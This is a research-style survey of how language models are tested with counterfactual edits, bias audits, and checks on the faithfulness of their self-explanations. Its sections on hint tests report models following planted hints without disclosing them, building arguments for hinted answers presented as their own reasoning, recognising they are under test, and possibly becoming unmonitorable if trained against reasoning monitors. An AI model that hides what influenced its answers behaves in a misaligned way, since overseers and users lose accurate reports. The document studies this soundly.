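Models' own reports of their sources conflict with the removal test when the models already know the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on simple facts they already knew. A model given a sentence stating that the capital of France is Paris answered "Paris" and named the document as its source, but when given an irrelevant sentence, it gave the same answer and named its own knowledge. The researchers kept only runs that followed this pattern, which were the great majority. Because the model could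 answer without the document, a removal test would count the first report as a false attribution.

The model doesn't produce these reports by simply checking the document again. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache for later use. After the model had answered, Afendulev and colleagues replaced the stored numbers for the document with those for a different one, then asked the model about its source. The report never changed. When they instead copied in the numbers for the question and answer from a run with a different document, the report matched that run every time, even though the wording of the question and answer was identical in both runs.

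The report therefore depends on something the model computed while answering. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether this result records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. If it records use, the removal test misses a real influence. Otherwise, the model is naming a source that agrees with its answer, much as in post-rationalisation.

### Who needs to know about dependence

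A customer who asks an assistant how long her warranty lasts only needs the cited page to support the answer. If she opens the page and it promises two years, she can hold the shop to that, even if the assistant answered from memory. Support is also enough for anyone else who reads the source before relying on the claim.

When a user suggests an answer and wants a second opinion, it matters whether the assistant's answer depends on her suggestion. If the assistant agrees only because she suggested it, its agreement is no evidence that she was right. She can check this directly with a removal test, which shows whether the assistant gives the same answer without her suggestion.

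When the shop's staff change the warranty to three years, they need to know whether the assistant will follow the new page, so they should test it with rewritten passages. A removal test could raise a false alarm, because an assistant that can give the old term without the page may still follow a page that contradicts it.

*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a removal test for an assistant that decides whether a company complies with regulations. A citation is valid only if removing the cited paragraph changes the decision. The test would reject a sound citation whenever the model had learned the rule in training or another paragraph repeated it. A compliance officer who has to justify a decision needs a paragraph that supports it. If she wants to rely on the assistant after the regulation changes, she also needs evidence that its decisions follow the amended text.

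Wallat and colleagues argue that faithful citations would let readers who don't open the sources judge an answer by the credibility of those sources. That works only if the citation meets all three conditions, because a model can depend heavily on a credible source and still misread it.

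## Explaining an answer by changing the input and testing again

Staff who want to know whether the shop's assistant will follow a new warranty page can rewrite the page and ask the same question again. They can also change any other part of the input, such as the customer's tone or the personal details she mentions. A behavioural test is a planned version of this comparison. It explains an answer by finding a change to the input that would have changed the answer, although more than one internal computation could produce the same result.

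### Measuring the effect of one change

Suppose the assistant also decides on refunds, and it has refused a customer who mentioned that she runs a business. The staff suspect that this detail led to the refusal. To find out, they can take five steps:

1. State the hypothesis in advance: describing the customer as a business makes a refund less likely.
2. Write two versions of the request that differ only in that description.
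3. Run each version several times, starting a new conversation each time.
4. Compare how often the assistant grants the refund.
5. Repeat the comparison on other requests.

The effect is a difference in probability:

effect = P(refund | no mention of a business) − P(refund | described as a business)

The assistant grants the refund in 17 of 20 runs without the description and in 9 of 20 runs with it, so the estimated effect is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. Its standard error is

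√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.137

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.67. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be modest or very large. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take nearly 600 runs of each version.

This formula relies on a normal approximation. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that approximation for tests of language models because such tests rarely provide many independent samples. Newcombe's method, which works better with small samples, gives an interval of about 0.10 to 0.62, so the conclusion holds here.

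Running each version once would be a poor test. If the true probabilities of a refund were 0.85 and 0.45, a pair of runs would show a refund turning into a refusal only 47% of the time (0.85 × 0.55). The rest of the time, the two answers would match or change from a refusal to a refund.

The 40 runs also cover only one request, and a change can have opposite effects on different inputs. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes improved a model's performance and sometimes lowered it. The staff should use this customer's own message to explain why she was refused. They need many requests to learn whether the assistant generally treats businesses differently, and they should look at the spread of effects as well as the average.

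Many answers are free text that varies from run to run, which makes them harder to compare than counts of refunds. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that samples many responses before and after a change and converts each into a vector that represents its meaning. The method then estimates how far the whole distribution of responses has shifted and how likely such a shift would be by chance.

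### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the staff run 300 independent tests and the assistant never makes a wrong decision. If it failed 1% of the time, the probability of no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The staff can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

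A rate of 1% may still be too high, because an assistant that handles 50,000 requests a month could make up to 500 wrong decisions within that limit.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If all 300 requests were short and polite, the result doesn't apply to long, angry requests or to ones written to trick the assistant. Rewording 30 requests ten times each doesn't produce 300 independent tests, because versions of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together.

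### Changes that should and shouldn't alter the answer

Some tests change a detail that should alter the decision. If the policy allows 30 days for returns, moving the purchase date from last week to last year should turn a refund into a refusal. Other tests change a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the customer's name. The staff need both kinds, because an assistant that refuses everyone would pass the name test, and one that changes its decision after every edit would pass the date test.

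Paired inputs that differ in one attribute are also useful when nobody knows the right decision. The staff may disagree about whether a borderline request deserves a refund, but they can test whether describing the customer as a business changes the outcome.

Much of this approach comes from software testing, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted to language systems with CheckList, a method and software tool. Users list the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation, and write up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in ways that shouldn't affect the output, and a directional test changes it in ways that should move the output in a known direction.

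CheckList revealed failures in commercial services that rate whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the label Google's service assigned in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed 90% to 100% of the time. These systems date from 2019, so the rates are only of historical interest.

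Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, focused on edits that change the correct answer. They worried that models could use shortcuts in standard test sets. In one reading test, for instance, "2" is the most common answer to questions that begin with "How many", so a model can score well without reading carefully. They proposed that experts make small edits to existing test items. Changing "two" to "three" makes a caption that correctly describes two dogs false, but keeps nearly all the words that might serve as a shortcut.

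A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues point out that such tests can only reveal failures, since a model that passes may still fail on a nearby input that the set doesn't include.

### A gender effect that paraphrasing reproduced

When an edit to the input changes a model's answer, the feature the investigator meant to change may not be the cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, 919 medical exam questions about patients, then swapped each patient's gender. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and had a program paraphrase one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference is about seven questions out of 919, well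 within chance, so the 14.9% is not good evidence that gender influences the model's diagnoses.

Changing gender in a text also changes its wording, which could itself affect the model's output. There is also more than one way to make the change, since replacing "male" with "female" is a different edit from changing only the pronouns. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted change with a harmless paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens. They applied this method to an earlier study, which had concluded that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than they influenced doctors' decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. An uncorrected 5% threshold would produce about six such results by chance.

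This removes the evidence for a gender effect but doesn't prove that there is none. The flip rate is the share of answers that change, regardless of direction. Gender swaps could consistently push answers towards one diagnosis while paraphrases push them in all directions, and the two rates could still match. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the direction of each change. This revealed a clear gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the stricter comparison can still find real effects.

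The 14.1% is also worrying because a patient has reason to complain if her diagnosis depends on how someone worded a sentence, regardless of how much her gender affected it.

Making the model's output deterministic doesn't remove this problem. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an audit in which the model always picks its most probable token, so random draws can't affect the comparison. The investigators add a block of patient context containing one phrase, such as one about insurance or housing, and compare the urgency rating with the rating for a prompt without the block. They attribute any shift to the phrase, but the extra block itself could also cause it. They could check this by adding a block with a neutral phrase.

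Oh and Demberg (2025) report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" is enough to alter models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about those judgements don't hold up.

In the refund example, the staff could compare "I bought this for my business" with "I bought this for my brother". If both sentences lower the chance of a refund equally, the mention of a business isn't the reason for the drop.

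### Do names and gender change decisions?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications, with 1,336 to 2,500 applications per task. A language model proposed attributes that might matter, then wrote two versions of each application, one with a given attribute and one without. The attribute's effect is the difference in acceptance rate between the two versions.

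Pairs in which both versions get the same decision provide no evidence of an effect. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the pairs that differ, which should split about evenly if the attribute has no effect. These invented results for 1,000 pairs show why the split matters:

| Accepted only with the attribute | Accepted only without it | Effect | Decisions that changed | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
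|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.00006 |
| 270 | 230 | 0.04 | 50% | 0.07 |

The effect is four percentage points in both rows, but in the second row it could easily be noise, because the model changes its answer half the time.

Testing many attributes also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 attributes that have no effect and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of attributes they test.

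The effects in hiring were about three to five percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names that sound Black. In the loan task, adding one sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points. The models seldom gave any of these factors as a reason for their decisions. Several versions of the gender test, such as changing pronouns, changing first names or adding the word "male", showed effects in the same direction, so a quirk of wording is a less likely explanation.

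An automatic check discarded 42% of the proposed attributes because the two versions differed in other ways, and it may have missed others with the same problem. A third of the reported effects have 95% intervals that include zero, which is odd for effects that passed a stricter test, unless the intervals ignore the pairing and are therefore too wide.

An audit of newer models found almost no evidence that names signalling race or gender changed their outputs. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and tested each profile under 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after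 correcting for multiple comparisons. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

Such a result means little unless the test could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported a penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran used extra data to rule out a penalty that large in the hiring rankings, but couldn't rule one out in lending or triage.

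The study's design also produced a misleading result. In one subset, the applications that happened to carry Black names were weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording compared with 3.39 for the others. As a result, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 points on identical applications. Being listed first also raised candidates by 0.11 positions, which is larger than any racial effect in the rankings, though the data don't firmly establish that difference.

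Models can also recognise that they are being tested. They always ranked all four candidates as equal when the profiles differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These equal rankings don't show that a model has no preference, because the instructions allowed ties and the candidates were nearly identical. Vohra and Ravikiran instead based their ranking results on candidates of varying quality, where the models said unprompted that it was a test only 2% of the time.

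The two audits don't necessarily contradict each other. They used different models and applications, and Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race and gender only through names. Vohra and Ravikiran also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, but that probably doesn't explain the different results, since reasoning seemed to bring the small rating effect closer to zero. Finding out which difference matters would require changing one at a time.

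### Do models favour their own answers?

Developers often use language models as judges to compare two answers, and many studies have found that judges prefer answers they wrote themselves. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) checked the answers against known solutions and reports that the judge's own answer is often better. The preference alone therefore doesn't show that a model recognises and favours its own work. It is suspicious when the judge's own answer is wrong or inferior.

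Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for these cases. A model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. They therefore replace the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measure

excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer)

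On reading questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but it gave another model's wrong answers a probability 7.6 percentage points higher, so the first figure alone doesn't show favouritism. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3%, which was 6.5 points more than it gave another model's, so some favouritism remained. When earlier experiments were repeated with this control, about half of their findings lost statistical significance. The models tested are now old, but the control would work just as well on current ones.

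### Choosing what to change

A test also depends on which altered inputs the investigator chooses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to choose them badly when measuring simulatability gain, which is how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

The change can be too small. Altering one attribute at a time misses effects that appear only in combination. Suppose the assistant is strict with businesses only when they return something late:

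| Customer | Probability of a refund, returned on time | Probability of a refund, returned late |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Business | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the staff start from a request that was on time, describing the customer as a business changes nothing, and they may wrongly conclude that customer type never matters. Testing all four combinations of timing and customer type reveals the effect.

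The altered text can also be incoherent or irrelevant. Inserting random words produces inputs that no customer would send. Automatic edits can produce impossible inputs. When Mayne and colleagues tried an existing method on records of breast cancer patients, some of the altered records were medically inconsistent. A model's response to such a record shows little about how it responds to real patients' records.

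Finally, a changed input can test something other than the explanation. In an example from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Then asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mainly tests the model's recall of a dollar bill's weight. Similarly, replacing "business" with "freelance photographer" would partly test whether the assistant classifies freelancers as businesses.

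Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by drawing the altered inputs from real datasets. For a given heart patient, they choose other patients whose records differ in at most two features. The records are realistic and can reveal combined effects. But when two features differ, a changed answer can't be attributed to either one, so the approach suits their purpose better than that of the staff investigating a refusal.

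One of their examples, from a set of moral dilemmas, shows how much a well-chosen change can reveal. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, and it chose to continue. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, so it chose the men's deaths both times. But the model answered each version only once, so a firm conclusion would require repeated runs.

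### How much changes when the prompt doesn't

Random variation is a particular problem for deep research agents, because a small difference early on can lead to different searches and then to different pages. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. They compared every pair of reports by dividing the number of items that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either:

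overlap = items in both reports / items in at least one report

The median overlap was 0.12 for the names of organisations, products, techniques and the like, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would share only one or two. Even when two reports mentioned the same thing, they hardly ever cited the same page for it. Each new report added names at nearly the same rate, so the ten together were far from covering everything the agent might mention.

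The reports agreed most about the names of countries and known hacking groups, which are few, and least about the names of security products and techniques, of which there are many.

These figures come from one agent and one question. Pykälä and Kaski couldn't tell how much of the variation came from finding different pages and how much from writing differently about the same ones. Matching exact addresses also understates the agreement, because pages at different addresses may contain the same information.

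Almost all the citations in the agent's reports change from one run to the next, even with the same prompt, so an investigator cannot measure the effect of a prompt change by comparing one report from before with one from after. She needs several reports from each prompt, and the overlap in citations between prompts has to be lower than the overlap among reports from the same prompt. Reports from the same prompt already share so few citations that she would do better to compare the reports' conclusions. If she can give the agent a fixed set of pages, she can also test how it writes without the variation from its searches.

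## Testing the model's own explanations

The staff could also ask the assistant why it refused the refund. Suppose it replies that the box had been opened, and doesn't mention that the customer runs a business. This takes one question instead of 40 runs, but the staff still have to find out whether the reply describes what led to the refusal.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a model is asked to explain an output, its reply isn't really an explanation. The program runs the model again, and the model predicts tokens that suit the new request, as it did for the first output. It has no record of the training data, weights or internal activations that produced the first output, so there is no more reason to believe the second output than the first. Sarkar thinks the same holds when a single prompt asks for both an answer and an explanation.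 He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. Although the lawyers had asked for confirmation rather than an explanation, they made the mistake Sarkar has in mind by treating one output as a check on another.

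Sarkar calls an accurate self-explanation "theoretically impossible" if no information about how the answer arose is available when the model explains it. This argument is a good reason not to trust a self-explanation just because the model wrote it, but it doesn't prove that self-explanations are wrong, because some of that information may be available within a conversation. Afendulev and colleagues found that a model's report of its source depends on numbers it had stored while answering. An explanation can also be right about which details of a request mattered without describing anything inside the network, and staff can test that by changing those details.

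Sarkar still thinks these texts can be useful as arguments that prompt people to think critically about an answer. He suggests that a system asked to explain itself should reply that it can't, then offer arguments for and against what it wrote.

### Adding a hint

In a hint test, an investigator adds a cue that favours a particular answer, such as "I think it's B". If the model switches to B, she checks whether its explanation mentions the cue. The usual score is

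disclosure rate = answers that followed the hint and mention it / all answers that followed the hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the approach in 2023. They added suggested answers to prompts, or arranged the worked examples so that the correct options formed a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning didn't mention the cause.

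In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%, although reasoning that can influence the answer might be expected to reveal more than an explanation written afterwards. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

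Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint favoured, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to size. The kind of hint mattered too:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
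| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question give this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a more lenient definition of acknowledgement. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3% under one judging procedure and 98.9% under another. A model's disclosure rate therefore depends on both the hints and the judge used to measure it.

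Some of the missing acknowledgements may not be failures, because the content of the hint may not have influenced those answers. Young compared one run with the hint against one run without it, so some answers may have changed only because the prompt was worded differently, as in the paraphrasing experiment by Yang and colleagues.

Even when a model's reasoning mentions the hint, its final answer often doesn't, so a user who sees only the answer may never find out about it. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the admission. I find that too strong, because the prompt told the models to select an answer, not to explain it.

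### Harder and less visible hints

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They corrected for answers that the model would have given anyway:

excess = share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it − share that match the hint when there is none

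When the hint simply stated an answer, the excess ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The main comparison used only 60 questions per model, so an excess of 0.03 is about two questions and may be chance, but 0.38 is too large to be chance.

Other hints revealed the answer only through a calculation. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model can't do the calculation without writing it out, it can't follow the hint without leaving evidence in its reasoning. The results mostly support this. For most models, the excess fell close to zero, and GPT-5.5's fell to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it nearly always disclosed them. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17, though it received a different kind of puzzle. The test can't distinguish a model that was unable to solve the puzzle from one that solved it and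 ignored the result.

Models also tended to write out calculations they could have done silently. Dhoot and colleagues varied the type and difficulty of the puzzles, and no model silently followed more than 30% of the hints of any type, even when it could solve the puzzles without written reasoning. The researchers suspect this is a habit from training and warn it could disappear if developers train models against a monitor that reads the models' reasoning.

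The OLMo-3 models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, show how training can affect disclosure. After training on example responses, the model followed hints most often but also disclosed this most openly. It often worked out the correct answer, identified that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present this as its own reasoning.

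Deployed assistants also pick up cues from sources other than the user's message. The shop's assistant might look up a customer's profile and find that she dislikes being offered repairs. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The study counted an answer as disclosed only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

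All 15 models disclosed less often when the text came from a tool, by between 0.08 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also disclosed less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. The share of all answers that follow a preference without disclosing it is

undisclosed share = share that follow the preference × (1 − disclosure rate)

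If half the answers follow the preference and the model discloses this in its reasoning for 60% of them, the undisclosed share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of all answers. This share was higher for tool results than for user messages in every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the undisclosed share rose for user messages.

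Each preference had only two sides, so some answers may have matched it by chance. If tool results influenced models less than user messages did, more of the matching answers in the tool-result cases would be coincidences, and the model would have had no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue, but this doesn't remove every coincidence. So although the difference between tool results and user messages is well established, it is unclear how much of it reflects hidden influence.

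### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A hint test checks only for the cue that the investigator planted. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare everything an explanation names with everything that measurably affects the answer. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Most of the explanations cited skills, traits or age, and none cited gender.

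In this method, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version several times. A concept's effect is how far changing or removing it shifts the distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second model also records how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. The score is the correlation between these frequencies and the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match.

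With invented results for the refund assistant, the comparison might look like this:

| Detail of the request | Measured effect | Explanations that name it |
|---|---|---|
| The box had been opened | 0.5 | 90% |
| The customer runs a business | 0.4 | 0% |
| The receipt was missing | 0.3 | 70% |
| The customer was polite | 0.0 | 10% |

The correlation is 0.52, but it would be 0.99 if 80% of the explanations named the business. The individual rows are more useful to the staff than the correlation because they show which reason is missing. The correlation also wouldn't change if every figure in the last column were halved, even though the explanations would then leave out the important details much more often.

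Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and others hid the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer. These models are old, and the method, like any that edits the input, needs a paraphrase control.

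### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help someone predict its decisions in similar cases. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a test. A model answers a question about, say, a heart patient and explains its answer. A second language model, the observer, is given the question, the answer and a similar patient's record. It predicts the first model's answer for the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the question for that patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

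The improvement matters more when there is less room for it, so they divide it by the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so they remove 30% of the observer's errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations make predictions worse. The measure becomes unstable when the observer is nearly always right without explanations, because one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.20 to the gain if accuracy starts at 0.95, but only 0.03 if it starts at 0.70.

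The experiment covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. The results are averages over five observers. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

The explanations could help the observer even if they reveal nothing specific to the model, because any sensible remark about heart disease might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

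| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage may come from hidden reasoning that a model can draw on when explaining its answer, but the Gemma models don't produce such reasoning and still had a small advantage.

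Self-explanations have a real but small advantage. Other models' explanations achieved about 88% to 95% of the same gain, although those models were given only the question and the first model's answer. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from knowing how a competent model would approach the question. This supports Sarkar more than the paper's title, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, suggests, but it does not support his claim that self-explanations have no special standing at all.

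### Explanations that mislead every observer

Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and roughly 6% to 9% for the leading commercial ones. One example is GPT-5.2's answer to the traffic dilemma, in which it chose the men's deaths both times. When continuing straight meant killing the men, it explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures because the numbers were equal. Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue straight with the genders swapped too, but it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

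Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect the difficulty of describing how the relevant factors combine. Although the dilemma suggests that models conceal biases they have learned not to admit, this doesn't seem to be the usual cause. When models predicted a person's income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. However, the moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

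Some of the errors came from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the explanations, because each model answered each question only once. Even an observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### Asking for an edit that would flip the answer

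A model can also explain its answer by editing the input in a way that should change that answer. The assistant might claim that it would have granted the refund if the box had been unopened. The staff can test this claim by submitting the edited request in a new conversation.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then made a minimal edit to the text, intended to change its own answer, and judged the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as evidence.

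When some models were told to identify the key evidence before editing it, their edits became smaller and agreed better with the human markings, but changed the models' answers less often. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the instruction made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

I'm not sure the trend with model size shows better self-knowledge. The basic prompt told the model which answer the edited text should produce. Replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful" in a review would change the judgement of almost any competent model, so a larger model may succeed because it reads and edits better. Comparing the larger model's edits with those of another model, as Mayne and colleagues did with written explanations, would test this.

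A stricter task is to name the smallest change that would alter the answer. Suppose the assistant grants refunds of up to £180 and has just refused one of £250. If it says that it would have refunded £20, it is right but reveals little about the limit, whereas an answer of £179 is within £1 of it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) sets tasks of this kind, and one version of its prompt tells the model to predict its own response to each edit it considers. The paper concludes that such explanations are unreliable. This is consistent with the high success rates of larger models on reviews, since an edit can easily change the answer and still be much larger than necessary.

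### Training models to explain themselves

A model can be trained to explain its answers using approximate explanations obtained by ablation, since nobody can write down the correct ones. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replaced each word of a text in turn with a blank and found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then trained the model to name that word, to blank it out, or to replace it with a word that would change the answer. They counted an explanation as faithful if making the edit it described changed the answer.

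They trained two older models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three tasks. The scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. These are the results for the larger model when it judged whether tweets were positive:

| What the model had to do | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the deciding word | 14% | 26% |
| Blank out the deciding word | 11% | 20% |
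| Replace a word to change the answer | 30% | 60% |

Despite the low scores, the explanations that failed the test weren't necessarily wrong. Often no single word decides the answer, so even the most influential one fails. When ablation was used to pick the most influential words, removing them changed the larger model's answer in only 30% of a sample of tweets.

Training on one type of explanation also improved the others, and a model that had learned to name deciding words in tweets did slightly better on other tasks. But by Doi and colleagues' own figures, the larger model's accuracy at identifying the topics of news headlines fell from 82% to 60% after it was trained to name the deciding words in them, although they report no serious loss of accuracy on the original tasks. A model that has become less certain of its answers may also change them more easily when a word is removed, which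 would raise its score without improving its explanations.

CREDIT, the method by Zhou and colleagues, also takes its training labels from measured effects, but its labels are about whole pieces of information, such as a user's suggestion. Both methods improve a model's reports of certain measured effects, but neither guarantees accurate reports about other influences.

### Why some tests find unfaithful explanations and others find useful ones

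Hint tests look for the omission of one particular influence, while prediction tests measure how much useful information an explanation contains overall. The same explanation can do badly on one and well on the other. Suppose the assistant always blames the opened box and never mentions that the customer runs a business. An observer predicts its decisions on 100 similar requests:

| What differs from the original request | Requests | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
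|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the box was opened | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Whether the customer is a business | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 85 |

The normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50, higher than for any of the 18 models. But a test of whether the assistant discloses the effect of running a business would give the same explanation a score of zero. Both results are correct, because the explanation gives one real reason and leaves out another.

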